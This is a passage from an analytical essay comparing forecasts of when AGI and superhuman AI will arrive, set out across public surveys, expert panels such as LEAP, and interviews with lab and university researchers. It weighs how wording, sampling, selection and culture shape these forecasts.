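Later surveys seem to show a larger gap. In 2023 the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to possible minds in machines, asked US adults about timelines in its AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The median respondent expected AGI in 2 years and superintelligence in 5. That autumn, the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2047, 24 years away.

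The AIMS questionnaire did not define AGI or superintelligence. People who have never seen the phrase "artificial general intelligence" have to guess its meaning from the words themselves. They may well think of ChatGPT, which could already answer questions on almost any subject in 2023, and in that case two years is a cautious estimate. Researchers have a much higher standard in mind. The two groups can therefore give different forecasts because they understand the term differently, even if they agree about how fast AI is improving.

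Differing definitions may not explain all of the difference between researchers and the public. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll defined superhuman AI, and 49% of respondents still expected it within five years, though the poll's introduction may have encouraged them to give early dates.

How far the public seems to differ from researchers depends heavily on the wording of the question researchers answer, even when its terms are defined. In Grace and colleagues' results, the researchers' date is 2047 for machines that can do every task and 2116 for the automation of every occupation. AIMS respondents' date for AGI is about 2025, so the public seems to expect AGI 22 years earlier than researchers by the first measure and 91 years earlier by the second.

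Forecasts also depend heavily on when the survey was taken. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the researchers' date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier, and their date for the automation of every occupation moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

When two separate surveys produce different dates, the gap between them is a sum:

observed gap = difference in beliefs + effect of wording + effect of survey date + effect of recruitment

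An observed gap between researchers and the public combines any real difference in belief with the effects of question wording and survey date. Wording alone can shift forecasts by 69 years and one year's news by 13, so a gap of 20 years doesn't even establish which group expects superhuman AI sooner. In the Swedish survey by Fors Connolly and colleagues, only 28% of respondents thought that AI would ever do all types of jobs as well as humans, so the typical answer was "never", which is later than either of the researchers' dates. Taken at face value, this survey suggests that the public expects superhuman AI later than researchers do, while AIMS suggests that the public expects it much sooner.

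### AI with subjective experience

Comparisons are much more informative when both groups answer the same question at about the same time. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues did this with 582 AI researchers and 838 US adults for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). They asked for the probability that, by certain dates, there would be AI systems with subjective experience, meaning systems that feel or perceive something from their own point of view.

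| AI with subjective experience | Median researcher | Median US adult |
|---|---|---|
| By 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Never | 10% | 25% |

The public gave a higher probability than researchers did that conscious machines will exist by 2034, but a lower probability that they will exist by 2100. It also gave a much higher probability that they will never exist. Which group appears to expect conscious machines sooner therefore depends on the year people are asked about.

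These forecasts are weak evidence about timelines for superhuman AI, because a machine could outperform people at every task without feeling anything, and someone who thinks that only living things can feel will answer "never" however fast AI improves. They do show that one group's forecasts can be both earlier and later than the other's, depending on how they are compared, and the same pattern appears in forecasts of what AI will do.

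### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The most thorough current comparison is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. Its members answer five or six forecasting questions about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers the first three rounds, in which 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public took part.

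LEAP's experts are a broader group than Walsh's. They consist of 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Murphy and colleagues wanted people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, and used citation counts, conference papers, contributions to leading models, and jobs at institutions that study AI to find them. More than half are economists or policy specialists, who may know a great deal about AI without being able to build it.

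The experts who replied differed somewhat from those invited. Of the respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement strongly interested in the risks of AI, compared with 14% of the people invited. About 8% worked at top AI labs, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for this, and the main results hardly changed.

Most of the public respondents came from the institute's earlier studies, some of which had lasted several weeks. Murphy and colleagues weighted their answers to match the US population on age, gender, race, income, education and party. But weighting can't correct for differences between people who enjoy long forecasting exercises and people who would never start one. The typical public respondent spent 29 minutes on each survey, the typical expert 44 and the typical superforecaster 90.

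Unlike an ordinary poll, LEAP offers panelists prizes for accuracy, which gives them a reason to report what they really think. It also shows them background information with each question, including recent figures where these exist. For example, panelists forecasting how many ride-hailing trips in the United States will use driverless cars can first see how few do now. This gives the public some of the knowledge that experts already have. LEAP therefore measures what members of the public believe after a short briefing, which may differ from what they would tell a pollster without one.

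| Forecast | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, 2030 | 20% | 12% |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| Best AI score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) by 2030 | 75% | 50% |
| Sales of recently approved US drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs, 2027 | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| The same share of drug sales, 2040 | 25% | 15% |
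| Chance that AI's impact by 2040 at least matches that of electricity or cars | 63% | 43% |
| Chance that it at least matches that of the printing press or Industrial Revolution | 32% | 22% |

The last two rows are averages and the others are medians. On most of these questions the public expected less from AI than the experts did, the opposite of what Walsh had found for HLMI. Murphy and colleagues compared the groups on 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster progress. The public predicted significantly less progress on 71% of them and more on 21%, with no clear difference on the rest. The 68 forecasts come from only 14 questions, since people gave several dates and several levels of confidence for many of them, so they are weaker evidence than forecasts from 68 separate questions would be.

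The groups also overlap a good deal. Ignoring ties, a randomly chosen expert would predict faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time. For driverless cars in 2030, where the difference is larger, the figure would be about 63%. Members of the public also disagree with each other more than experts do. Murphy and colleagues split the spread of the forecasts into each person's own uncertainty and the disagreement between people. Disagreement accounted for 51% of the spread among experts and 63% among the public.

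In drug discovery, knowledge can lower a forecast for one date and raise it for another. The public expected AI-discovered drugs to have a larger share of sales in 2027 than the experts did, but a smaller share in 2040. One panelist with a low forecast explained that approval usually takes more than ten years and that no AI-discovered drug seemed to have begun the last stage of trials. Someone who knows this will expect a small share in 2027, whatever they think of the technology. Approval time matters much less by 2040, so the forecast depends more on how good they think AI will be at finding drugs.

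It is less clear that technical understanding explains the gap between experts and the public. If it did, we might expect computer scientists and AI company employees to forecast faster progress than economists and policy specialists. Murphy and colleagues compared each pair of expert groups on each forecast and found significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%). Chance alone would produce about 5%. The groups are small, so the comparisons could have missed real differences, but they showed no gap as consistent as the one between experts and the public.

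Superforecasters qualify by accurately predicting events such as elections and wars, and need not know anything technical about AI. Their forecasts did not differ significantly from the experts' in 69% of cases. When they did differ, superforecasters usually predicted less progress. The median superforecaster expected driverless cars to have only 8% of ride-hailing trips in 2030, below even the public's 12%. But for drug sales in 2040, they predicted 45%, far above both other groups.

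The public's lower forecasts might also come from low effort or poor comprehension. A person who doesn't understand a question about mathematics benchmarks might pick a number near the one on the screen. To check this, Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had not. Neither group consistently expected more progress than the other, which counts against this explanation for the difference from the experts.

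### The dispute over the scenario question

On one LEAP question, the public again expected faster progress than the experts did. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. Murphy and colleagues reported in the first version of their paper that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance of being the closest match to reality, and the average member of the public gave it 26%.

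The panelists had not given that probability, because nobody had asked for it. The question was what percentage of LEAP's panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best description of what had happened. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, works through why this is different. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, the expert thinks, 90% of the panel will recognise it, and if it doesn't, 20% will choose "rapid" anyway. The share of the panel that the expert should expect to choose "rapid" is then:

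(0.23 × 0.90) + (0.77 × 0.20) = 0.36

The institute scores these answers by squared error, so people score best by giving the average of the outcomes they expect. For this expert, that average is 36%, even though the expert's own probability of rapid progress is 23%. The numbers are adapted from one of titotal's examples. Someone with a completely different view of AI could give the same answer if they also viewed the panel differently.

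It is also unclear which question people thought they were answering. The scenarios filled three and a half pages, with no reminder of the question at the end. According to titotal, one superforecaster admitted misreading the question. If so, many members of the public probably did too, which would make the published figures a mixture of probabilities and predicted votes.

This uncertainty could explain the gap between the groups, which is only three percentage points. Even if both groups gave rapid progress a 20% chance, a gap of that size could arise because the public expected about four percentage points more mistaken votes for "rapid" than the experts did. The result is therefore weak evidence that the public expected faster progress.

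The institute corrected the paper to state that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will say that the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. It defended its choice of question on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, but anyone can count the panel's votes, so the institute can score the forecasts. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the paper, told titotal that the error had no large effect on the results because several pieces of evidence supported each of the five main findings. He seems to be right about the comparison with the public, since leaving the question out removes one of the few results that went the other way. But titotal reasonably calls it a key question, because few others in the survey dealt with AI progress as a whole. The proposed remedy is to ask people directly for their own probability, then ask a separate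 question about the panel that the institute can score.

Yarrow Bouchard, who first spotted the error, also objected that even the slow scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher, so anyone who expected less had no suitable option. Bouchard suspects that making the slowest scenario so ambitious influenced the answers. If so, the effect was probably strongest among people with no settled view of AI, which is another reason to give little weight to the public's 26%.

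### Forecasts from 2026

Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) and researchers from several American institutions conducted a separate survey about AI's future capabilities and economic effects. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI capabilities by 2030, which doesn't fit the view sometimes expressed that economists and the public haven't noticed AI's progress. The groups may still disagree about how far the advances will go, since a person can expect much better AI by 2030 and still think that superhuman AI is fifty years away.

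The panel's first published dates for AGI come from LEAP's eighth round, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Each date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The table also includes two questions about a benchmark from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR measures how long software tasks would take a human expert, then finds the longest tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, here 80%.

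| Median forecast, spring 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the panel recognises AGI before 2100 | 80% | 80% | Not reported |
| Year of AGI, if before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | Not reported |
| Longest task by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year when AI can do tasks of 8 hours or more | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of this round gives no AGI date for the public, so LEAP can't yet be used to repeat Walsh's comparison directly. Its other dates show that people can expect AGI early without special knowledge of AI. Superforecasters, who were chosen for their forecasting record on other subjects, gave a median date three years earlier than the AI experts did. That gap is small compared with the experts' own uncertainty, which ranged from a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 to a 75% chance by 2065.

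Of the forecasts made by all three groups, the closest to an AGI date is when AI will be able to do eight-hour software tasks. The public expected this in 2037, seven years later than the experts and nine years later than the superforecasters. Doing these tasks is much easier than outperforming professionals in every desk job, so someone who doesn't expect the former until 2037 probably wouldn't expect the latter any sooner.

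The public's later date comes from what it expected after 2026. When the survey opened, the longest tasks that AI could do on this measure took 1.5 hours, and all three groups expected that to at least double by the end of the year. The median member of the public expected 3 hours at the end of 2026 and 8 hours in 2037. That is about 1.4 doublings in eleven years, or nearly eight years per doubling. The same calculation gives a little over three years per doubling for experts and about 20 months for superforecasters. These figures are rough, because the two medians in each group may belong to different people. But every group seems to have expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, and the public expected by far the biggest slowdown.

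Three hours was a low estimate even for 2026. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

On at least one question, the public expected faster change than the experts did. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when there would be three companies each worth at least $10 billion with no more than five full-time employees. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the public's median forecast was the end of 2031, a year before the experts' and two years before the superforecasters'. In the same round, the public expected less construction of large data centres by 2030 than the experts did. People may find a tiny company worth billions easier to imagine than a statistic about electrical capacity, but one question isn't enough to tell.

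### Changes since 2025

The panel had not given AGI dates before 2026, so its answers can't show whether those dates have moved. The institute did repeat its question about AI's impact on society by 2040. Panelists gave probabilities for several levels on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level changed as follows:

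| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The public expected the least from AI in 2025 and raised its forecast the least over the following nine months. The gap between its forecast and the experts' grew from 0.68 to 0.81 levels, and the gap with the superforecasters doubled from 0.32 to 0.64. Among the experts and superforecasters, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, and the averages rose because somewhat more of the others moved up than down.

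One explanation is that the experts and superforecasters follow AI closely and saw much more of the progress in those months than most of the public did. Karpathy's observation about people who have only tried old, free chatbots would fit this. But the scale measures effects on society, and a person could keep up with AI's progress and still doubt that society will change much by 2040.

### Whether the old gap remains

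On most questions that both experts and the public have answered since 2025, the public expects slower progress than the experts do, a reversal of the earlier gap. The same is probably true of when AGI will arrive, but this is unproven because LEAP's published results don't include a date from the public. In polls that don't directly compare the two groups, such as the Future of Life Institute's survey, the public still gives very early dates.

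Part of the reversal probably comes from researchers changing their minds. Walsh's AI experts gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2061, and Grace and colleagues' researchers said 2047 under a stricter definition. Walsh's readers had said 2039, so a shift of this size among researchers would close most of the gap even if the public's views had stayed the same. It would not explain why the public in LEAP expects later dates than the experts do, so something else must have changed as well.

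A likely reason is that the surveys asked different kinds of questions. Walsh asked about a single remote event and gave no figures. LEAP's panelists mostly forecast quantities they can look up, and they see the current value first. People who know little about a subject tend to give estimates close to a number they have just read. When a technology is growing quickly, an estimate close to the current value amounts to a prediction of slow progress. If this is what happened, the same people could tell one pollster that superhuman AI is five years away and tell LEAP that AI will assist with only a tenth of working hours in 2030. The institute could test this by showing the current figures to only a random half of its public panel.

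The surveys also sampled different people. Walsh's amateurs had followed a link from an article about an AI triumph, while LEAP's are regular survey-takers weighted to resemble the whole country. Neither sample is a good guide to how the other would have answered, and no one has asked the same kind of readers Walsh's question again.

Since the reversal, the less informed group's error would be to expect AI progress too late, whereas in 2017 sceptics could say that the public expected it too soon. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with how AI advanced over the following 18 months and found that the public and superforecasters had underestimated progress by more than AI experts had.

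## Differences among AI researchers

Karpathy's observation was about differences among people who all use AI, so comparing machine-learning researchers with each other tests it better than comparing them with the public. These researchers all know how AI systems work, but those at frontier labs can also use new models before anyone outside the company. If early access to new models makes superhuman AI seem nearer, lab researchers should give earlier dates for it than university researchers.

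### Two early polls

When Müller and Bostrom ran the polls for *Future progress in artificial intelligence* in 2012 and 2013, most AI researchers worked on narrow problems and a small minority pursued general intelligence directly. The polls covered both kinds of researcher:

| Group | Replies | Even chance of HLMI (median) | Even chance of HLMI (mean) | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI (median) |
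|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 2073 | 90% |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 2092 | 60% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 2097 | 55% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 2072 | 50% |

The AGI conference attendees' median date for HLMI was ten years earlier than that of the most cited authors. Nearly all the attendees did technical work, so a lack of technical background doesn't explain the gap. They differed from other researchers in their commitment to general intelligence as a goal. The gap also depends on using medians, because the mean dates are almost identical. The two groups disagreed more about what would follow HLMI. The AGI attendees thought superintelligence would very probably arrive within 30 years of it, while the most cited authors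 gave that an even chance.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point out that about 68% of the respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey came from conferences that the pollsters had run. They add that people who agree to predict when AGI will arrive probably already take the idea seriously. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at one of those conferences, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents to answer. Only three did, and two of them gave earlier dates than their group's median, but three answers are weak evidence about the 25 people who still did not respond.

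Later surveys have met similar refusals. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined to answer the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues after reading its questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of them were written from the perspective of people who fear extinction. In the survey's journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report that 15% of the people they contacted took part. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, so enthusiasts probably did not dominate the sample. But this also means the survey's well-known date of 2047 comes mostly from researchers who had given the question limited thought.

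Etzioni's March 2016 poll seemed to contradict the earlier one. He asked 193 AAAI Fellows, researchers whom the association honours for long and significant contributions, one question about superintelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 answered. None expected superintelligence within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% thought it would never arrive.

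The two polls are compatible, although Etzioni argued that these results refuted Bostrom's, as Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell relate in their MIT Technology Review reply, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. The most cited authors in Bostrom's poll gave HLMI an even chance by 2050 and superintelligence an even chance within another 30 years. Anyone with that view in 2016 would have had to choose "more than 25 years". Russell, who has argued for years that advanced AI could be dangerous, chose that answer, as AI Impacts notes. Because the answer covers both 2045 and 2500, the poll shows that senior researchers did not think superintelligence was imminent, but not how far away they thought it was.

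### University researchers since 2024

From summer 2024 to spring 2025, a panel of 24 experienced researchers examined the state of the field for AAAI. The panel also surveyed 475 AI researchers (Smith, 2025, *Report on the future of AI research*), 76% of whom thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. According to a post by Teun van der Weij on the forum LessWrong, 67% of the respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies.

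The panel did not ask for a date, although sceptics often cite the 76% as a forecast. A researcher could think that AGI needs one more idea and expect that idea within three years, while another could think that scaling will work but will take until 2080 because chips and electricity are expensive. The answers do suggest that most academics saw an obstacle that more computing power alone would not remove.

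The 76% probably also comes from fewer than 475 people, because AAAI (2025) let respondents choose which of the report's themes to answer questions about. The theme on robots and other AI with a physical body was chosen by 31%. Most percentages in the ethics and safety chapter are exact multiples of 1/160 (58.75% is 94 out of 160, for example), so about 160 people seem to have answered those questions. If a similar number answered the AGI questions, the margin of sampling error would be about seven percentage points. The 76% would still show a clear majority, but people who choose to answer questions about AGI may hold stronger views on it than those who skip them.

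A much larger survey found academics more divided about whether AGI will come at all. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues invited almost 100,000 people who had recently published AI papers to take part in the summer of 2024. They analysed 4,260 responses, 77% of them from people at universities or research organisations. 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% neither agreed nor disagreed. The question did not define AGI, and people who think AGI is inevitable may not think it is near. The result is compatible with the AAAI panel's, since a researcher can believe both that AGI is inevitable and that present methods won't produce it.

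O'Donovan and colleagues did not report opinions on AGI by employer, but they did ask researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. Hype was the answer of 7% of researchers in companies and 4% of those elsewhere. It was also the answer of 10% of those who doubted AGI, compared with 2% of those who believed in it. These figures give no sign that working in industry goes with a belief in AGI. However, most companies that employ AI researchers are not frontier labs, so the figures don't show what staff at OpenAI or Anthropic think.

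In the same paper, O'Donovan and colleagues draw a different prediction about closeness from the sociology of technology. People who work most closely with a technology should be less certain about it than people one step removed, because they see its problems every day. They conclude that "distance lends enchantment" in AI too, but their results support this only weakly. They did not measure how certain researchers were or how closely each worked with the newest systems, and the researchers were more positive than the British public about the balance of AI's benefits and risks. If the prediction is right, engineers who train frontier models should give wide ranges of dates, and the managers and investors around them should sound the most certain.

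### Interviews at labs and universities

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) provides more direct evidence, from interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs and four used to. Nine were academics, from PhD students to professors. The other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

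The interviews were about whether AI will automate AI research. AI that designs better AI could start an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of systems builds a more capable one faster than the last. Someone who expects that to happen soon has a reason to expect superhuman AI soon afterwards.

Field and colleagues asked whether there was already a clear path to automating AI research or whether major obstacles remained. Most of the lab researchers thought steadily improving current methods would be enough. The academics were more divided, and several thought automation would require conceptual breakthroughs. Former lab researchers had mixed views, and people from nonprofits and other companies mostly saw major obstacles.

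One lab researcher estimated that AI would be able to complete 40-hour software tasks with a 50% success rate by about the spring of 2027. METR's measurements suggested that the length of tasks AI can complete at that rate was doubling about every four months, and reaching 40 hours would take perhaps five more doublings, or 20 months from the interview. A PhD student objected that current language models can't produce ideas that change the direction of a field, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will do so. The student still expected AI to find much more efficient ways of training models within a year or two.

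Opinions varied within each group. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, while one lab researcher expected AI self-improvement to come gradually rather than through a sudden breakthrough. In the interviews, lab researchers tended to see fewer obstacles than professors did. This suggests that they expect superhuman AI sooner, but Field and colleagues did not report predicted dates by group.

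The sample limits what the interviews can show about researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom 25 took part. They found seven by searching for papers with terms such as "intelligence explosion" and eight through conference workshops. The other ten came through professional contacts and snowball sampling, in which participants suggest further participants. Snowball samples tend to include many people who know and agree with each other. The interviewers tried to counter this by asking for people who might disagree, but some of the contacts came from an AI safety training programme that also funded the study. Academics who write papers or attend workshops on self-improving AI have also probably thought about it more than most professors. The gap between lab staff and typical academics could therefore be wider than it was in the interviews.

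With so few people, even a large difference could be due to chance. If, to use invented numbers, six of the seven lab researchers and four of the nine academics saw a clear path, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 15% of the time even if affiliation made no difference. The way opinions were sorted adds further uncertainty. Field and colleagues had Anthropic's model Claude classify the transcripts, and the example prompt they published includes each participant's type of organisation. If the prompt for the question about obstacles also included it, Claude may have read an ambiguous answer as more confident because it came from a lab.

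Location may also be a confounder. Participants who knew Chinese research communities described widespread scepticism there about an intelligence explosion, and several Europeans described similar scepticism in Germany and Britain. Part of the difference between labs and universities could therefore be a difference between Silicon Valley and other places. But the effect of location may depend on the question, since the researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey who had studied in Asia expected HLMI earlier than the rest.

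### *Pacing the Frontier*

In July 2026 a far larger number of lab employees took a public position on automated AI research by signing *Pacing the Frontier*. The 1,171 signatories include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientist of OpenAI. They state that the leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and they see a real risk that AI would then improve faster than people can learn to understand or control it. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately control the pace of AI progress.

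The statement contains no date, and automated AI research is not the same as superhuman AI. The statement also attributes to the companies, not to each signatory, the belief that automation could be close. Someone who gives automated research a one-in-five chance by 2035 could sign because they think the world should prepare for it. One signatory, Laura Weidinger of Google, commented that if AI will be as transformational as electricity, people should be deliberate about how they introduce it.

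A petition cannot measure average opinion, because it records only agreement. To estimate average opinion, its organisers would need to know how many employees saw it and what those who didn't sign thought. The signatories would be 23% of 5,000 eligible employees, but only 6% of 20,000. Those who did not sign may include people who expect no rapid progress, people who expect it next year but oppose slowing it down, and people who never opened the email. Some employees may also have signed because the head of their company had. The petition does show that more than a thousand people at these companies take the possibility of rapid progress seriously enough to sign.

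### Leaders in AI safety

People who work to prevent disasters from AI give some of the earliest dates for AGI. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in this field, asked attendees when AGI would have a 50% chance of existing. They defined it as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2033 among the 59 attendees who let the organisers publish their answers, and half of these answers fell between 2031 and 2036.

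The latest date any of them gave was 2045, five years earlier than the median date from LEAP's experts a few months later. The summit's definition of AGI includes manual jobs, which LEAP's leaves out, and some attendees said they would have given earlier dates for office work alone. The difference in definitions is therefore unlikely to explain the whole 17-year gap between the medians.

Self-selection very likely explains much of the difference. Someone who expects AGI in 2100 has less reason to spend a career preventing an AI catastrophe, and someone who worries mainly about discrimination by present systems is more likely to work in AI ethics and attend other conferences. The summit's median therefore comes from people who had already concluded that the problem was urgent. Their answers also show that people can expect AGI soon without working at a frontier lab, since attendees came from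 across AI safety and many of the field's arguments rest on public evidence.

### Information, selection or culture

If lab researchers expect superhuman AI sooner than academics with similar training do, they may have better information, may have joined a lab because they already expected it, or may have picked up the belief from colleagues.

Seeing new models early could affect lab researchers' forecasts a good deal, even if labs are only months ahead. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' date for HLMI moved by 13 years in about 14 months. At that rate, seeing new models six months before the public would shift a forecast by five or six years. This is probably too high for a typical half-year, because that period included the release of ChatGPT. Outsiders would also catch up each time a lab released a model, so the gap would last only as long as the labs stayed ahead. Their lead may grow.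 Of the 20 participants who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected labs to keep models internal if they can do AI research, and only a fifth expected public release.

Some lab researchers say that working there changed their minds. A former lab researcher told the interviewers that people inside remember the objections others raised two and four years earlier, and have seen them turn out to be false. But much of the evidence they use is public. The researcher who counted doublings relied on METR's published results, which any academic can read. Inside access also doesn't seem to make progress easy to predict. Matthew Rahtz and Stephanie Chan, who both work at Google, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Rahtz, who had evaluated AI capabilities for three years, called the recent pace "a shock", and Chan wrote that progress kept surprising her however often she updated her predictions.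 Their surprise suggests they had expected slower progress, which we would not expect if lab staff routinely exaggerated.

Selection can produce a large gap in beliefs without any difference in knowledge. Suppose, in a hypothetical group of 1,000 equally skilled graduates, 200 expect AGI within ten years. If 30% of those 200 join a lab, compared with 5% of the other 800, the labs hire 60 believers and 40 doubters. In the labs, 60% then expect AGI within ten years, compared with 16% of the graduates who went elsewhere, though nobody has changed their mind. Interview participants described this process when they said that "deep believers" often leave academia for frontier labs. The gap would widen further if doubters later resigned from the labs.

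Lab culture may then reinforce these beliefs. Every current lab researcher interviewed reported regular discussions at work about self-improving AI, and one praised the company's leaders for raising the subject themselves. Another said that even colleagues who don't believe in AGI take part. Universities have the opposite culture. A professor told Field and colleagues that academics who don't criticise an idea seem not to know enough about it, and a PhD student said that anyone who brings up an intelligence explosion risks looking like "a bit of a crackpot". According to AAAI, AI researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future after several "winters", when over-promising had damaged the field's reputation.

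Culture is therefore as good an explanation for academics' late forecasts as for lab employees' early ones. Academic caution began as a sensible response to failed predictions, but such a habit can outlast the conditions that justified it. Culture may also affect what people say more than what they believe. A professor who privately expects AGI by 2035 might not put that in a grant application, and a lab employee who doubts that date has a financial reason to stay quiet. This problem is smaller in anonymous surveys than in interviews and signed statements.

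The existing evidence does not show which of the three explanations is right. For example, the mixed views of the four former lab researchers could mean that doubters tend to leave, that belief fades without colleagues to reinforce it, or that people who leave lose access to new information. LEAP found no consistent difference between its computer scientists and its AI company employees, so the gap may be smaller than the interviews suggest, or limited to the few frontier labs.

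Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by following people through their careers. They would ask machine-learning students when they expect superhuman AI, first before the students choose a job and then every few months afterwards. If selection explains the difference, future lab employees will already give earlier dates as students. If information explains it, lab employees' dates will move when they first use an unreleased model, and academics' dates will move the same way once the model is public. If culture explains it, lab employees' dates will gradually get earlier over months of employment, even among new staff who work far from the models. Until someone runs such a study, the safest conclusion is that selection contributes, because people choose jobs partly by what they believe, and that the share due to information is unknown.

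### Disagreements that are not technical

Some disagreements would remain even if every academic could use the labs' unreleased models. Fisher and Severini divide participants in the debate into transformationalists, who expect AI to transform society, and sceptics, who doubt that it will. They argue that the two camps differ mainly over philosophy and history, and identify three questions that knowledge of current systems cannot settle.

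One disagreement is whether a machine can be intelligent at all. The philosopher John Searle argued that intelligence depends on biology, and someone who accepts this may answer "never" to a question about superintelligence, however well machines perform. The disagreement matters less for HLMI, because surveys define it by the work machines can do, and a machine could take over every job without meeting Searle's conditions.

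Researchers also disagree about how far ahead anyone can usefully predict. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who has worked at Google, extrapolates trends from the whole history of technology and expects humans and machines to merge in the mid-2040s. The economist Daron Acemoglu limits his estimates of AI's effects to ten years. Two researchers could agree completely about what today's models can do and still answer a survey differently because one thinks a forecast for 2050 is meaningless. That researcher might refuse to take part, as Dreyfus did, or pick a distant date to express doubt.

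The remaining question is whether technological progress will keep accelerating. Kurzweil believes that it grows exponentially overall. Theodore Modis, a critic who has spent decades fitting curves to such trends, believes that growth slows as it nears a limit and so follows an S-curve. In the standard S-curve, the growth rate at any moment is:

growth rate = r(1 − x/K)

Here x is the present level, K is the limit and r is the initial growth rate. When x is a tenth of K, the growth rate is still 90% of r, which is hard to distinguish from exponential growth in noisy data. Researchers can therefore disagree about whether a limit is close even when they look at the same measurements. Limits are also hard to locate. In 2005 Modis himself expected internet use to level off at around 72%, but Fisher and Severini report that it has since reached about 92% in the United States and is still rising.

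Fisher and Severini also describe progress as a contest between innovations and bottlenecks. They cite economists' estimates that research productivity, the progress made per unit of research effort, halves about every 13 years because new ideas become harder to find, so total effort has to double in that time to keep progress steady. A lab researcher who expects AI to multiply research effort many times will not see this as much of an obstacle. The PhD student who doubted that AI can produce important ideas would say that AI multiplies only the easier part of the effort.

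That dispute is at least partly open to evidence, so Fisher and Severini go too far when they say such questions have no scientific answer. When Field and colleagues asked participants what would change their minds, most could name something, such as an AI that trains a model entirely by itself or writes 10,000 lines of correct code. Someone can also think AGI is near without assuming exponential progress, contrary to Fisher and Severini's claim. Progress could follow an S-curve that flattens out well above human ability, so a researcher can agree with Modis about the shape of the curve and still expect superhuman AI by 2033.

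## Knowledge of AI and fear of it

How much people fear superhuman AI is separate from when they expect it, and someone who thinks it is distant can have more reason to fear it than someone who thinks it is close. The risk by a certain year is the probability that it arrives by then multiplied by the probability that it would then cause a catastrophe. In a hypothetical example, one person gives a 90% chance of arrival by 2040 and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it arrives, for an overall risk of 0.9%. Another gives a 20% chance of arrival by 2040 but a 30% chance of catastrophe if it arrives, for an overall risk of 6%.

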